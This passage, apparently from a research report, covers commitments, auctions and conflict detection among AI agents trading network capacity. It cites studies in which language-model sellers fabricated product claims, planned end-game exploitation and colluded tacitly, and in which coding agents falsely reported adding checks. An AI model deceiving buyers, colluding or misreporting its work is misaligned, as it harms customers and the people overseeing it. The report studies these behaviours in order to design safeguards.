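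However, Johnson gave the simple agents an important advantage by setting each one's chance of requesting capacity to exactly the number of units divided by the number of agents. The learning agents were never told either number. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing the ratio of units to agents at least as much as it shows the danger of sophistication. An operator could share that ratio with customers' agents without revealing who holds which units.

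Demand can swing further when agents move together. The learning agents typically split into two groups of three that took opposing sides, with one agent acting alone. Johnson roughly estimates how far demand can swing by adding the squares of the group sizes. This gives 19 for groups of three, three and one, compared with 49 if all seven agents moved together. The ten agents that switch paths together score 100, compared with 10 if each acted independently.

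Johnson also reports that some agents "profit handsomely" while the system fails. With only one unit, the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the favoured agents won 84.2% of the time. But holding back during an overload counted as a win. Since only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, about nine-tenths or more of those wins came from not using the resource, which would not be a profit for a company that needs capacity.

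Groups of language-model agents also tend to overuse resources that grow back, such as fish in a lake. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites an earlier study, GovSim, in which most groups failed to preserve such a resource. Overuse does less lasting harm to a network, because overloading a path in one hour doesn't reduce its capacity in the next. The same review cites experiments in which agents in markets learned to collude without being told to. Making commitments visible could therefore help competing sellers keep prices high, as well as helping customers avoid collisions.

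### When agents know the plan and still fail

Even agents with a common goal can fail after telling each other their plans. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to separate copies of the same program. They could exchange messages, and the researchers then merged their work and tested both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that did both jobs.

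On a smaller set of 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

The researchers read 50 of the failed attempts to find out what went wrong:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan but works as if the partner's code won't exist |
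| Commitment | 32% | An agent says it has added a check, but the check is missing after the merge |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

In the largest group of failures, the agents had the information they needed but didn't use it. A network agent could make the same error if it was told that agent B had taken 60 units but kept planning from an inventory that still showed 100 free. In double booking, by contrast, neither sales agent could have known about the other's contract.

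Messages helped the coding agents avoid editing the same lines, especially when the messages were early and specific. Merges conflicted 29.4% of the time when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% when none did. But being able to send messages did not significantly improve the overall success rate, even though some agents used up to a fifth of their steps on messages.

One pair of coding agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, so the finished program failed. Two network agents could agree to take 60 and 40 units of a path's capacity and still overload it if one means its average traffic and the other means its peak.

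## Making commitments visible and binding

An operator can stop its own sales agents from selling the same capacity twice because it controls the record they all use. Promises between companies are harder to secure because no system controls both sides. The companies rely instead on evidence, deposits, reputation or the courts, which they can use to penalize a broken promise but not always to prevent one.

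### Holding capacity while a customer decides

With a timed reservation, the operator sets capacity aside when it gives a quote and releases it if the customer doesn't accept in time. The negotiation draft by Janz and colleagues leaves this step open. On the path with 100 free units, a 30-second hold could work like this:

| Time | What happens | Free | Held | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A asks for 60 units; the operator quotes $90 an hour and holds them | 40 | 60 | 0 |
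| 10:00:01 | B asks for 60 units; the operator offers 40 now, or an answer at 10:00:30 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 10:00:20 | A accepts | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| 10:00:21 | B takes 40 units | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If A had not replied, the hold would have lapsed at 10:00:30 and B could have had its 60 units.

The operator has to check the free capacity and record the hold in a single step that no other sales agent can interrupt. Otherwise two agents could still double-book the path. In their draft on conflicts, Janz and colleagues compare such clashes to those between simultaneous changes to a database, and the remedy in both cases is to handle requests one at a time.

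A hold costs the operator money if the customer doesn't buy. At $90 the operator would make $30 an hour on the 60 units, so an unused 30-second hold costs it up to 25 cents, and a ten-minute hold for a person's approval costs up to $5. If holds are free, A's agent can reserve capacity with every operator while it shops around, or keep renewing a hold to keep B from buying the capacity. A small fee, credited to the customer if it buys, would discourage both.

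Reservations also favor whichever agent asks first. If B had asked one second before A, B would have got the 60 units, and the total surplus would have been $100 instead of $110. The operator could collect requests for a few seconds and then choose among them, but agents would wait longer for an answer.

### Reserving from several owners at once

A's computation might need both the path and ten servers that belong to a cloud company. If A gets the path but not the servers, it pays $90 an hour for capacity it can't use.

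Databases handle this kind of problem with two-phase commit. A coordinator asks every party whether it can go ahead. A party that can go ahead reserves its resources and replies yes, after which it may not back out. If they all reply yes, the coordinator tells them to go ahead. If anyone refuses or fails to answer, it tells them all to release what they reserved.

A party that has replied yes must wait for the coordinator's decision. If the coordinator crashes before sending it, the path and the servers sit idle. A time limit would free them, but it can also break the guarantee. The cloud company might receive the go-ahead while the operator, whose copy of the message was lost, reaches the time limit and releases the path.

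The protocol also assumes that everyone follows it, which is reasonable when one company owns all the machines but not when several do. If A is the coordinator, it can delay its decision to see whether prices fall. An operator that has replied yes can still sell the path to someone who offers more. Each yes between companies should therefore be a signed offer with a price, an expiry time and a consequence for withdrawing it.

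### Signed agreements and shared records

Janz and colleagues want agreements to be machine-readable so that a customer's software can reason about the obligations in them. *Agent Trust Negotiation* (Somoza, 2026) proposes a receipt for this purpose. Two agents exchange credentials, work out which actions both permit, and sign a receipt that records the result and when it expires. They can also publish the receipt in a log that outsiders can inspect. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft that expired on 30 November 2026.

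The credentials include a chain of delegation. For example, a company might authorise its network department, which authorises an agent. Each link carries a signature, an expiry date and an address for checking whether the issuer has revoked it. No link can grant more authority than the one before it. An operator can trace the agent's authority back to the company.

Somoza states that the protocol produces evidence but doesn't enforce anything. An operator could sign one receipt promising 60 units to A and another promising 60 to B, and both would be genuine even if the path couldn't carry 120. A shared record reveals the problem only if both contracts appear in it, both measure capacity in the same way, and someone compares the total with what the path can carry. The operator might also show A and B different versions of the record. If it published a hash of the whole record every minute,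 A and B could confirm that they were looking at the same version.

### Who is bound when an agent agrees

A signature from A's agent gives the other party little assurance if A can disown it. In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. So A can't disown a purchase just because nobody at the company saw it.

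The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), deals more directly with whose action it is when an automated system acts. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. If they haven't, the law attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't deny responsibility merely because the outcome was unexpected. The Model Law is a template for legislation and binds no one until a country enacts it.

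It does make an exception. The other side can't rely on an action if it knew, or should have known, that the responsible party could not reasonably have expected that action. Suppose a misplaced decimal point makes A's agent accept 60 units at $9,000 an hour instead of $90. A has a strong case, because an operator that normally charges $90 should recognise the mistake. If the agent accepts $120 because it bargained badly, A probably has to pay. A mandate that the operator can read may help A here, because an operator that has seen a $100 ceiling would struggle to argue that it thought A had approved $120.

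Section 10 of the US act deals with mistakes, which section 14 does not cover. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors in their messages and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. Companies therefore have good reason to sign an ordinary contract before their agents start trading. It could specify which keys bind each company, which checks each must run, and how quickly each must report an error.

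### Deposits and penalties

If the operator breaks a promise, a court may award damages to A months later, but A needs its low-delay path today. A deposit works faster because a third party already holds the money. *Agent-OSI* (2026), a proposed set of protocol layers for transactions between agents, includes such escrow as one way to settle a payment. It also ties each quote and receipt to one request with a one-time number and a hash of the request, so that nobody can reuse the quote or receipt.

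How large a deposit should be depends on what the operator could gain by breaking its promise and how likely the customer is to prove it. Suppose A has bought 60 units for $90 an hour, and another firm then offers $150 for them. If the operator refunds A and sells to the other firm, it gains $60. If A can prove the breach only half the time, the deposit has to exceed $120 to deter the operator.

Deterring every breach isn't always best, though. A values the capacity at $130 and is $40 worse off if it loses it. If the operator always had to pay A exactly $40 for a breach, it would still break the promise and keep an extra $20, and A would be no worse off. A larger penalty makes sense if A's real loss is hard to measure or the breach is hard to prove.

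In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested deposits in a simulated shop where GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods. Only the seller knew a product's quality before the sale. An honest seller made $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality one. A seller that passed off a low-quality item as high-quality made $6, and the buyer lost $4.

In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, a refundable $8 deposit backing their claim that an item was high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge a warranted claim and received the deposit if the claim was false. A seller who cheated with a warrant made $6 if unchallenged and lost $2 if challenged, so cheating paid less on average than honestly selling high quality once buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims.

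| Average over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sales of misdescribed goods | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of sales involving deception fell from 13% to 3%. Some deception remained, probably because sellers didn't have to offer a warrant and buyers didn't have to challenge.

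In the market with only ratings, every seller's stated plans included exploiting the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. An operator may face the same temptation near the end of a contract it doesn't expect to renew. A deposit still discourages this if the customer can claim it after the service ends.

Warrants were less reliable under some kinds of pressure. When Lei and colleagues sent sellers messages about higher platform fees or financial distress, average sales of misdescribed goods were at most 1.0 per run with warrants. When the messages were about a price war, the average was 8.0, compared with 9.8 in the market with ratings only. That difference is well within the variation between runs. The sellers could also talk to each other in these tests, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

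In this simulation, whether a challenge succeeded depended only on the item's true quality, which the buyer learned after the purchase. A network customer might know that its traffic arrived late but be unable to prove that the operator's path caused the delay rather than its own access line. Deposits for network capacity therefore need measuring points that both sides accept before the service starts.

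### Reputation when nobody can check the truth

Reputation needs no deposit, but it depends on complaints, which may be wrong. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied language-model sellers that wrote their own product listings. The sellers fabricated 63% to 80% of the claims they added under pressure to compete, even when told to be honest.

The researchers designed a penalty based only on the complaint rate. If about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the platform ignores complaint rates up to 7.5% and lowers a seller's reputation only for the excess. The penalty is harsher for sellers with good reputations, because buyers check their claims less carefully and catch fewer lies. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty proportional to all complaints.

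The penalty protected buyers mainly by sending fewer of them to dishonest sellers. The penalty alone barely changed what the sellers wrote. They became more honest only when software also followed each fall in their score with a short note containing an instruction to reconsider whatever might have caused the fall. A version of the note that stayed in memory reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models and by 17 and 34 points in the two closed ones. Explaining the penalty in the instructions every round worked much less well, and about half the claims were still false.

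An agent may therefore ignore a penalty that a rational seller would respond to. This matters less if the agent's owner watches its results and corrects it, as an operator losing customers presumably would.

Complaint rates are also unreliable when an operator has few customers. A single complaint produces a 5% rate with 20 customers and a 50% rate with two, so the platform couldn't tell a dishonest operator from an unlucky one. Reputation therefore works better for an operator with thousands of small customers than for one selling a specialised path to A and B.

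### Liability, and advice the customer can't judge

Sometimes a customer can't judge what it has bought even after using it. If an operator forecasts a breach and recommends an upgrade, and the service then runs well, the customer doesn't know whether it needed the upgrade. Car repairs and medical treatment pose the same problem.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used GPT-5.1 to simulate markets in which four sellers competed for four customers. Each customer had either a small or a big problem and didn't know which. A cheap treatment cost the seller $2 and solved only the small problem, while an expensive one cost $6 and solved either. A solution was worth $10 to the customer, and staying out of the market was worth $1.60.

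In a single round with no rules, sellers with no special goal planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Customers stayed away and the market collapsed. When sellers were liable, meaning they had to solve the problem, every customer took part. The sellers still overcharged. They set both prices at about $8, which left customers with $2. Theory predicts that competition would have given customers $5.

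The simulation enforced liability perfectly by removing the option to leave a problem unsolved, whereas a real customer has to show that the operator failed. Still, the result suggests that a guaranteed outcome, such as a maximum delay, protects a customer better than a promise to recommend the right service, and that the customer still needs competition or a price cap.

Reputation had mixed effects when the same agents met for 16 rounds. Letting customers recognise sellers raised the market's total income from $234 to $322 when sellers had no special goal. When sellers were instructed to maximise their own payoff, recognition cut average income from about $15 a round to $9.75. As long as the price was low, customers kept returning to sellers that had cheated them. A customer's agent should therefore have a fixed rule for dropping a supplier, because it may not use the supplier's record even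 when it has it.

### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

Some promises are worth making only if the other side makes one too. Suppose two operators could each keep spare capacity for the other's emergencies. Keeping it costs $10 an hour and is worth $30 an hour to the other operator. If both keep it, each gains $20 an hour. But whatever one operator does, the other saves $10 an hour by not keeping spare capacity, so without a binding agreement neither keeps any.

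Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined players who submit programs that can read each other's code. An operator could submit a program that keeps spare capacity only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If both operators submit this program, both keep capacity and each gains $20. An operator that submits anything else loses the other's help and gains at most $0.

For this to work, each operator must be able to read the other's complete code and verify that this code controls the network. Comparing code for an exact match is also fragile, because one extra space makes two identical strategies look different. Language models make the problem worse, since nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by reading its weights. The operators would do better to put the promise in a short fixed program that the model can't override, like the debit check on an intent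 wallet.

In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues replaced readable programs with a fixed set of commitment devices. Each player chooses a device, and its action depends on which device the other player chose. They designed the set to avoid circular promises. If both operators say "I will if you will", the promises hold whether both keep capacity or neither does. If one says "I will if you will" and the other says "I will if you won't", no combination of actions satisfies both promises.

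Here each side has to verify which device the other has chosen and that the other can't withdraw it, but neither side needs to see any code. An escrow service could provide this by holding both signed promises and activating them only once it has both.

Kalai and colleagues proved that in a two-player game such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Many of these outcomes are lopsided. One operator could offer to keep capacity 40% of the time if the other always keeps it, which would give the first $26 an hour and the second only $2, though the second still prefers that to nothing. Conditional promises make cooperation possible, but the operators have to bargain over which promise to make, and they can still commit to incompatible demands.

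### When the operator runs the auction

Payment rules such as those in a VCG auction give buyers a reason to bid honestly, but they depend on the operator following its own rules. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an operator could cheat. Two firms share a server with 3 units of capacity, and each can use 2. The first bids $10 a unit and the second bids $5.

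The first firm gets 2 units and the second gets 1. Without the first firm, the second would get one more unit, worth $5 to it, so the first pays $5. If the operator pretends that the second firm bid $6 for that unit, the first firm's bill rises to $6. The first firm sees only its own bid, allocation and bill, so it can't tell whether the operator lied or the second firm really bid $6.

An auction is credible if the operator can't gain by cheating in a way that no single buyer could detect. Akbarpour and Li had already shown that, when a seller offers one item, no auction with a single round of sealed bids can be credible, truthful and revenue-optimal at once. Revenue-optimal means that it earns the seller the most it can expect, given its beliefs about what buyers will pay. Lovén and colleagues proved the same for a class of markets with shared capacity, under these assumptions:

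- A single self-interested operator collects sealed bids in one round, and each buyer sees only its own bid, allocation and bill.
- Each buyer has one private number, its value per unit. The values are independent and come from probability distributions that satisfy a standard regularity condition.
- Every group of buyers has a limit on its combined capacity, and adding a buyer raises the limit of a large group by no more than that of a smaller group within it. At least two buyers compete for the same capacity.
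- There is some chance that one buyer's bid affects another's bill and that the operator could plausibly exaggerate it. This fails if, for example, one firm's value is always between $10 and $11 and the other's is always between $1 and $2.

Any two of the three properties are possible together:

| Properties | Mechanism | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue-optimal and truthful | Myerson's auction, which adjusts bids for the seller's beliefs and charges each winner according to the lowest bids that would have won its units | The operator can exaggerate a rival's bid |
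| Truthful and credible | A posted price per unit, with a fixed order for serving buyers | The operator earns less than it could |
| Revenue-optimal and credible | An auction with a minimum bid in which winners pay what they bid | Buyers bid less than their true values |

Lovén and colleagues showed that the last pair works under the restriction that the buyers are interchangeable to the seller. It is an open question whether a credible, revenue-optimal mechanism exists in general.

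The theorem does not cover firms A and B because each has separate values for 40 and 60 units, but an operator can cheat them in the same way, using the invented bid described earlier.

The operator gained little from cheating in simulations with 68 or 135 buyers. Exaggerating real bids earned it about 0.003% to 0.02% of the market's total value, and inventing a bidder earned about 0.9% to 2.2%. Neither changed who received capacity. With so many buyers, adjacent bids are close together, so the operator has little room to exaggerate. But in the example with two firms, it could raise the second firm's bid almost to $10 and nearly double the first firm's bill. A company that competes with only a few others for a path therefore has more reason to worry about cheating than the buyers in these simulations.

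However, the theorem assumes that a buyer objects only if no set of rival bids could explain its bill. A buyer that makes a purchase every few minutes could compare thousands of bills and notice that the rival bids needed to explain them seem implausibly high.

### Keeping the operator honest

Lovén and colleagues propose an ascending auction with a public record. As the price rises, each buyer announces directly to everyone when it reduces its demand or drops out. The operator publishes its capacity calculations with proof that they match a description of the network it committed to in advance. Buyers can then recalculate their own results. In tests of six kinds of cheating, these checks caught every attempt. The checks relied on a fixed list of approved participants, and without it an invented bidder went undetected in all 1,200 rounds.

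The operator can also put down a deposit, commit to its rules before the bidding, and reveal the results afterwards for checking. This can preserve revenue as well as honesty, but only under stricter conditions, including that each buyer wants a single unit. It is also too slow for auctions that must finish within 200 milliseconds.

The third remedy is to have an independent company run the auction for a fixed fee per unit delivered, while buyers pay the network's owner directly. The company then has no reason to inflate a bill, provided that it has no stake in the network or ties to the bidders and that demand exceeds capacity. Even a 10% share of the payments would give it one, because it would earn 10 cents from every dollar it added to a bill. An operator that sells its own capacity can't meet these conditions, so it would have to hand the auction to someone else.

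The owner could still lie about how much capacity it has. Suppose it has two units that cost nothing to supply, and two buyers each want one, valuing it at $10 and $9. If the owner offers both units, neither buyer displaces the other, so both pay nothing. If it offers only one, the $10 buyer wins and pays $9. The public record wouldn't reveal the lie, because it would look the same as the record of an honest auction of one unit.

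Lovén and colleagues offer a rule for this case. The auction pays the owner its costs plus the lowest profit the owner would have made at any capacity between the one it reported and a public maximum. If the public maximum is two units, the owner earns nothing extra by reporting one, since its profit at two would have been zero. The rule requires someone to know the owner's costs. It can also leave the owner with no profit, as it does here, and so with little reason to build more capacity.

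### What visible commitments give away

Companies have good reasons to object to public records. An ascending auction shows everyone the price at which each buyer dropped out, and a log of contracts shows competitors who is buying capacity and when. A trading firm that suddenly orders a faster path may reveal that it expects a busy day.

The record can contain much less than this. Lovén and colleagues require proof only of the capacity figures that come up during the auction, so the operator can keep the rest of its network map secret. Preventing double booking doesn't require showing customers prices or each other's names. The operator could publish the quantity in each contract in a sealed form that still lets the quantities be added up, like the one that can hide a spending ceiling, and prove that the total is no more than 100.

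A and B would each check that their own contract was on the list. An operator that had sold 60 units to each could not prove that the total of 120 was within the limit of 100, so it would have to leave one contract out, and that customer would notice. If B held 40 units, it would learn only that everyone else held at most 60. Both customers would need to see the same list, and someone would still have to verify that the path can carry 100 units.

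Collusion is a harder problem, because the visibility that lets customers see broken promises also lets cartel members see when one of them breaks their agreement. Suppose two operators can each supply A with 60 units at a cost of $60 an hour. They both quote $120 an hour and split the sales at random, so each earns an average of $30 an hour. An operator that secretly quotes $119 wins every sale and earns $59 an hour.

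Suppose the arrangement could last eight hours, and prices fall to cost once the other operator discovers the cheating. If a public record shows every price immediately, the cheat earns $59 and then nothing, compared with $240 for keeping to the arrangement. If prices are secret, the other operator notices only that it has stopped winning. Five losses in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so it might wait for five before reacting. By then the cheat would have earned $295, more than it would by keeping to the arrangement, so the cartel would probably collapse.

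Language-model agents may be able to collude without an explicit agreement. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which such agents tacitly colluded after meeting repeatedly in an auction, and Erlei and Meub cite similar behaviour among agents that competed by choosing how much to produce. Buyers can collude too, and a public auction lets them easily check that each member of their group dropped out as promised. The credibility results don't cover any of these kinds of collusion.

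Publishing quantities at once but prices only after a long delay would make the public record much less useful to a cartel. In the example, with a delay of five hours or more, the record would reveal cheating no sooner than the operator would suspect it anyway. An operator can still learn a rival's prices by posing as a customer and asking for a quote. Requiring proof of a genuine buyer's authority before quoting would make that harder, which is another reason to check who issued a wallet even when its ceiling stays hidden.

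## Detecting conflicts before and after agents act

Agents can keep every promise and still undo each other's work. One agent may tilt an antenna to improve coverage while another cuts the antenna's power to save energy, and neither breaks a promise. An operator therefore has to look for conflicts between agents' actions as well as between their promises.

In their draft on conflicts, Janz and colleagues distinguish agents that change the network from agents that only observe and report. A reporting agent can cause a conflict only indirectly, by leading another agent to act.

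### Five kinds of conflict

The draft sorts conflicts into five kinds:

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | No plan can satisfy both demands | One intent keeps a cell's throughput below 5 Mbps and another keeps it above 8 Mbps |
| Soft contradiction | The demands pull against each other, but both may be achievable | A customer sets a minimum bandwidth and a maximum cost |
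| Ordering conflict | The result depends on who acts first | Two agents update the same setting, and the later update wipes out the earlier one |
| Conflict of effect | Actions on different items interfere | A power-saving feature cancels the benefit of an antenna tilt |
| Clash with an unstated rule | An intent meets a rule that no agent expressed as an intent | An agent reroutes traffic onto a link that an engineer has closed by hand |

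A soft contradiction can appear and disappear as conditions change. In the earlier pricing example, A can buy 60 units within its $100 ceiling at 1.5 times the base price but not at 1.8 times.

Soft contradictions can also look like hard ones. Suppose A and B each request 60 of the path's 100 units. No plan satisfies both requests, but either firm would accept 40 at the right price. The operator can't tell this from the requests alone.

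Unstated rules, such as a router setting that an engineer entered years ago, are hard to handle because there is no other agent to negotiate with.

### Visible in the requests, or only in operation

Janz and colleagues think the choice of check should usually depend more on when a conflict becomes visible than on what kind it is. Some conflicts show up when software reads the agents' requests and plans. Others appear only when the network tries to carry out all the requests together. *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026), the slides for the draft, places hard contradictions, ordering conflicts and unstated rules mostly in the first group, and soft contradictions and conflicts of effect mostly in the second.

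Knowing the kind of conflict helps an operator choose a remedy, but the operator can act before harm occurs only if the conflict is visible in advance. A program that reads requests can block the contradiction between 5 and 8 Mbps before anyone commits to it. The same program would miss the conflict between the antenna tilt and the power-saving feature, because those two requests name different settings.

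According to the slides, hidden conflicts dominate live operation, but no counts are given. The grouping also doesn't always hold. A manual setting is visible in advance only if someone recorded it where the checking program looks, and an ordering conflict is visible in advance only if both agents announce their plans.

### What radio networks have already met

Mobile operators have had competing control programs since the self-organising networks of 4G. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) surveys 106 papers on the subject and describes a typical case. A phone's choice of cell depends partly on a setting called the cell individual offset. A load-balancing function lowers it to move phones out of a crowded cell, while a handover function raises it to stop phones from switching too early. Each function detects that its change has had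 no effect and repeats the change in the next cycle, so the offset never stabilises.

O-RAN, a newer design for radio networks, lets an operator run control applications from different vendors on the same controller. These applications, called xApps, adjust the network on timescales from 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group behind the design, recognises three types of conflict:

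- **Direct:** two applications set the same parameter to different values.
- **Indirect:** two applications change different parameters with a known link. Antenna tilt and the cell individual offset, for example, both move the boundary at which phones switch cells.
- **Implicit:** one application harms another's results through a link that nobody had recorded. An energy-saving application might switch off part of a cell's capacity, and the application responsible for service quality then sees congestion without knowing why.

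Direct conflicts roughly match the draft's hard contradictions and ordering conflicts. Indirect and implicit conflicts are both conflicts of effect, but they differ in whether anyone knew about the link beforehand.

The move from self-organising networks to O-RAN made conflicts harder to predict, and separate ownership takes this further:

| | Self-organising network | O-RAN | Enterprise and network agents |
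|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the software | Usually one vendor | Several vendors | Each side chooses its own |
| Whose goals it serves | One operator's | One operator's | Each principal's |
| Who can list the interactions in advance | The vendor | Nobody completely, because vendors hide their code | Nobody, beyond what the agents disclose |
| Who can block a change | The operator | The operator, at its controller | Each company, in its own domain only |

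Results from O-RAN are probably optimistic for agents with different owners, because an O-RAN operator can install a monitor that reads every command and can remove an application that misbehaves.

### Four checks

An operator can look for conflicts at four points, and catching one early is usually cheaper.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What agents must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
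| Compare intents and plans | Incompatible limits and totals above capacity | Side effects that nobody has recorded | The result or setting each agent wants, where and when |
| Lock or sequence shared items | Overwritten changes and steps in the wrong order | Effects on anything outside the lock | Which item each agent will change, and for how long |
| Try the joint change on a digital twin | Side effects that the twin models | Whatever the twin leaves out or gets wrong | The full planned change, and enough about each network to simulate it |
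| Measure effects and roll back | Harm that shows up in measurements | Harm that nobody measures or can undo | Recent actions with their times, and the affected measurements |

### Comparing intents and plans

To compare requests, software needs them in a form it can check. Janz and colleagues want the interface between agents to carry intents, plans and candidate actions in such a form. They point out that a proposed IETF architecture for AI network agents defines an interface between agents but barely covers conflicts between two agents that use it.

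The agents also need agreed definitions, which A2A doesn't supply. *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems* (Janz, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that two agents could establish a shared basis for exchanging information by conversing, instead of relying on a data model their developers agreed in advance. So far, this is only a possible direction for research.

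*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) tested a request checker on a real 5G radio with five phones and three slices. One application divided the cell's capacity among the slices. Another guaranteed one phone in each slice 40% of the cell's capacity. The three guarantees added up to 120%, and each was larger than its slice's share, which never exceeded 39%.

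Each application logged the time, its own name, the slice or phone it was changing and the value it requested. In 17 minutes, the checker recorded 147 direct conflicts, 49 indirect ones and 11 that it labelled implicit.

These counts don't show how often conflicts arise in practice, because the researchers built the conflicts in. Every time the second application ran, it created three direct conflicts and one indirect one, and the checker ignored repeats within 20 seconds. The implicit conflicts were repeated changes to a slice's share, which fluctuating traffic alone could have caused.

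The checker also read what the applications requested, not what the network did, so its direct count includes guarantees that the base station had rejected. The slices' shares weren't strict limits either, and slices exceeded them in 39% of readings over the first 150 control cycles. The researchers didn't measure whether any phone received worse service, so some of these contradictions may have had no effect on users.

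Finding indirect conflicts requires knowing which settings affect which measurements, as well as reading the requests. Engineers can list these links by hand, but a base station may have thousands of settings. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (2026) proposes learning the links from network data, representing them as a graph and searching it for patterns that indicate a conflict.

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, trained three models to classify conflicts among 5 to 50 simulated applications. These are the results for ten applications and a medium rate of conflict:

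| Model | Accuracy | Average score across classes (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 97.0% | 66.6% |
| Bi-LSTM, which reads events in sequence | 98.4% | 83.1% |
| Graph neural network trained with extra examples of rare conflicts | 99.98% | 99.8% |

Accuracy is misleading here because only 5% to 7% of the records contained a conflict, so a program that always answered "no conflict" would be 93% to 95% accurate. The macro-F1 score penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms, and gives each type of conflict the same weight as "no conflict". It shows that the plain graph network was much worse at recognising the rare types.

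The researchers labelled the training data with a fixed rule program, so even the near-perfect model has only learned to imitate those rules, and the program itself scores 100% by definition. The models can reach the same answers about 3.2 times as fast in a simulation based on central Dublin, but the test can't show whether they would find a conflict that the rules miss. According to the survey by Wadud and colleagues, none of the graph-based detectors it discusses has been shown to discover links automatically across vendors whose applications work in unknown ways.

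Similar doubts apply to other detectors in the survey. One group reported 93% accuracy at finding contradictory service requests with a language model, but pattern-matching rules compared the requests and the model explained the result. Another group labelled 22.6 million control messages to train detectors of out-of-order messages. In most of the tests where the fault was more common than normal operation, the detectors scored within 0.001 of a program that always reported a fault.

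Agents with separate owners may also lie about their plans or preferences. The survey describes a five-cell simulation in which a control function that reported false values could reduce overall performance by 10%. None of the surveyed methods uses a truthful mechanism to discourage false reports.

### Locking and sequencing

With a lock, an agent reserves an item, changes it and releases it while other agents wait. A lighter method gives each item a version number. An agent reads version 7, prepares its change and submits it on the condition that the item is still at version 7. If another agent has already changed the item, the system rejects the update and the first agent has to read the item again.

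Making every agent wait its turn is slow and often unnecessary. In a study from the survey, software identified which steps in 144 plans depended on each other. It met the same ordering constraints as running every step in turn, but left 87% to 89% of step pairs free to run in either order.

Locks reveal little about an agent's purpose, which suits companies that don't trust each other. But they protect only the items that someone thought to lock. If one agent locks an antenna's tilt, another can still change the antenna's power without breaking the lock, and the two changes can conflict.

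### Amazon's outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an ordering conflict that disrupted a large part of Amazon's cloud. DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into addresses.

One program, the DNS Planner, regularly produced new plans listing the addresses to use. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied them. Before starting work on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, two Enactors interfered with each other:

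| Step | Delayed Enactor | Faster Enactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that its plan is newer than the last one, and starts work | |
| 2 | Gets held up and keeps retrying | Applies a much newer plan everywhere |
| 3 | Overwrites the newer plan for DynamoDB's main address | Starts deleting old plans |
| 4 | | Deletes the old plan that the delayed Enactor has just applied |

DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer pointed to any servers. The missing plan also prevented any Enactor from applying another, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the DNS records in about two and a half hours, but knock-on failures in other services continued until the following afternoon.

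Amazon already protected each update against simultaneous changes, but left a gap between checking a plan's version and applying the update. The same kind of gap lets two sales agents double-book a path. An Enactor that compared versions in the same step as each update would have rejected the old plan. A clean-up program that checked that a plan was out of use before deleting it would have limited the damage. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the fault before turning them back on.

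Amazon owned both Enactors, which used the same plans. It had no reason to make either one mislead the other, and it could switch them both off. If the Enactors had belonged to different companies, each company might have had only half the record needed to work out what had happened.

### Trying the change on a digital twin

A digital twin can reveal a conflict that doesn't appear in any request. Simulating the antenna tilt and the power-saving feature together can show the operator that coverage doesn't improve, even though each change looks fine when tested alone.

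The result is only as reliable as the twin, which can become less accurate as the real network's traffic and equipment change. The twins in the capacity experiments described earlier could also miss rare delays. Janz and colleagues therefore say that an operator has to establish case by case whether a twin is good enough to support assurances, or only to rank and reject options.

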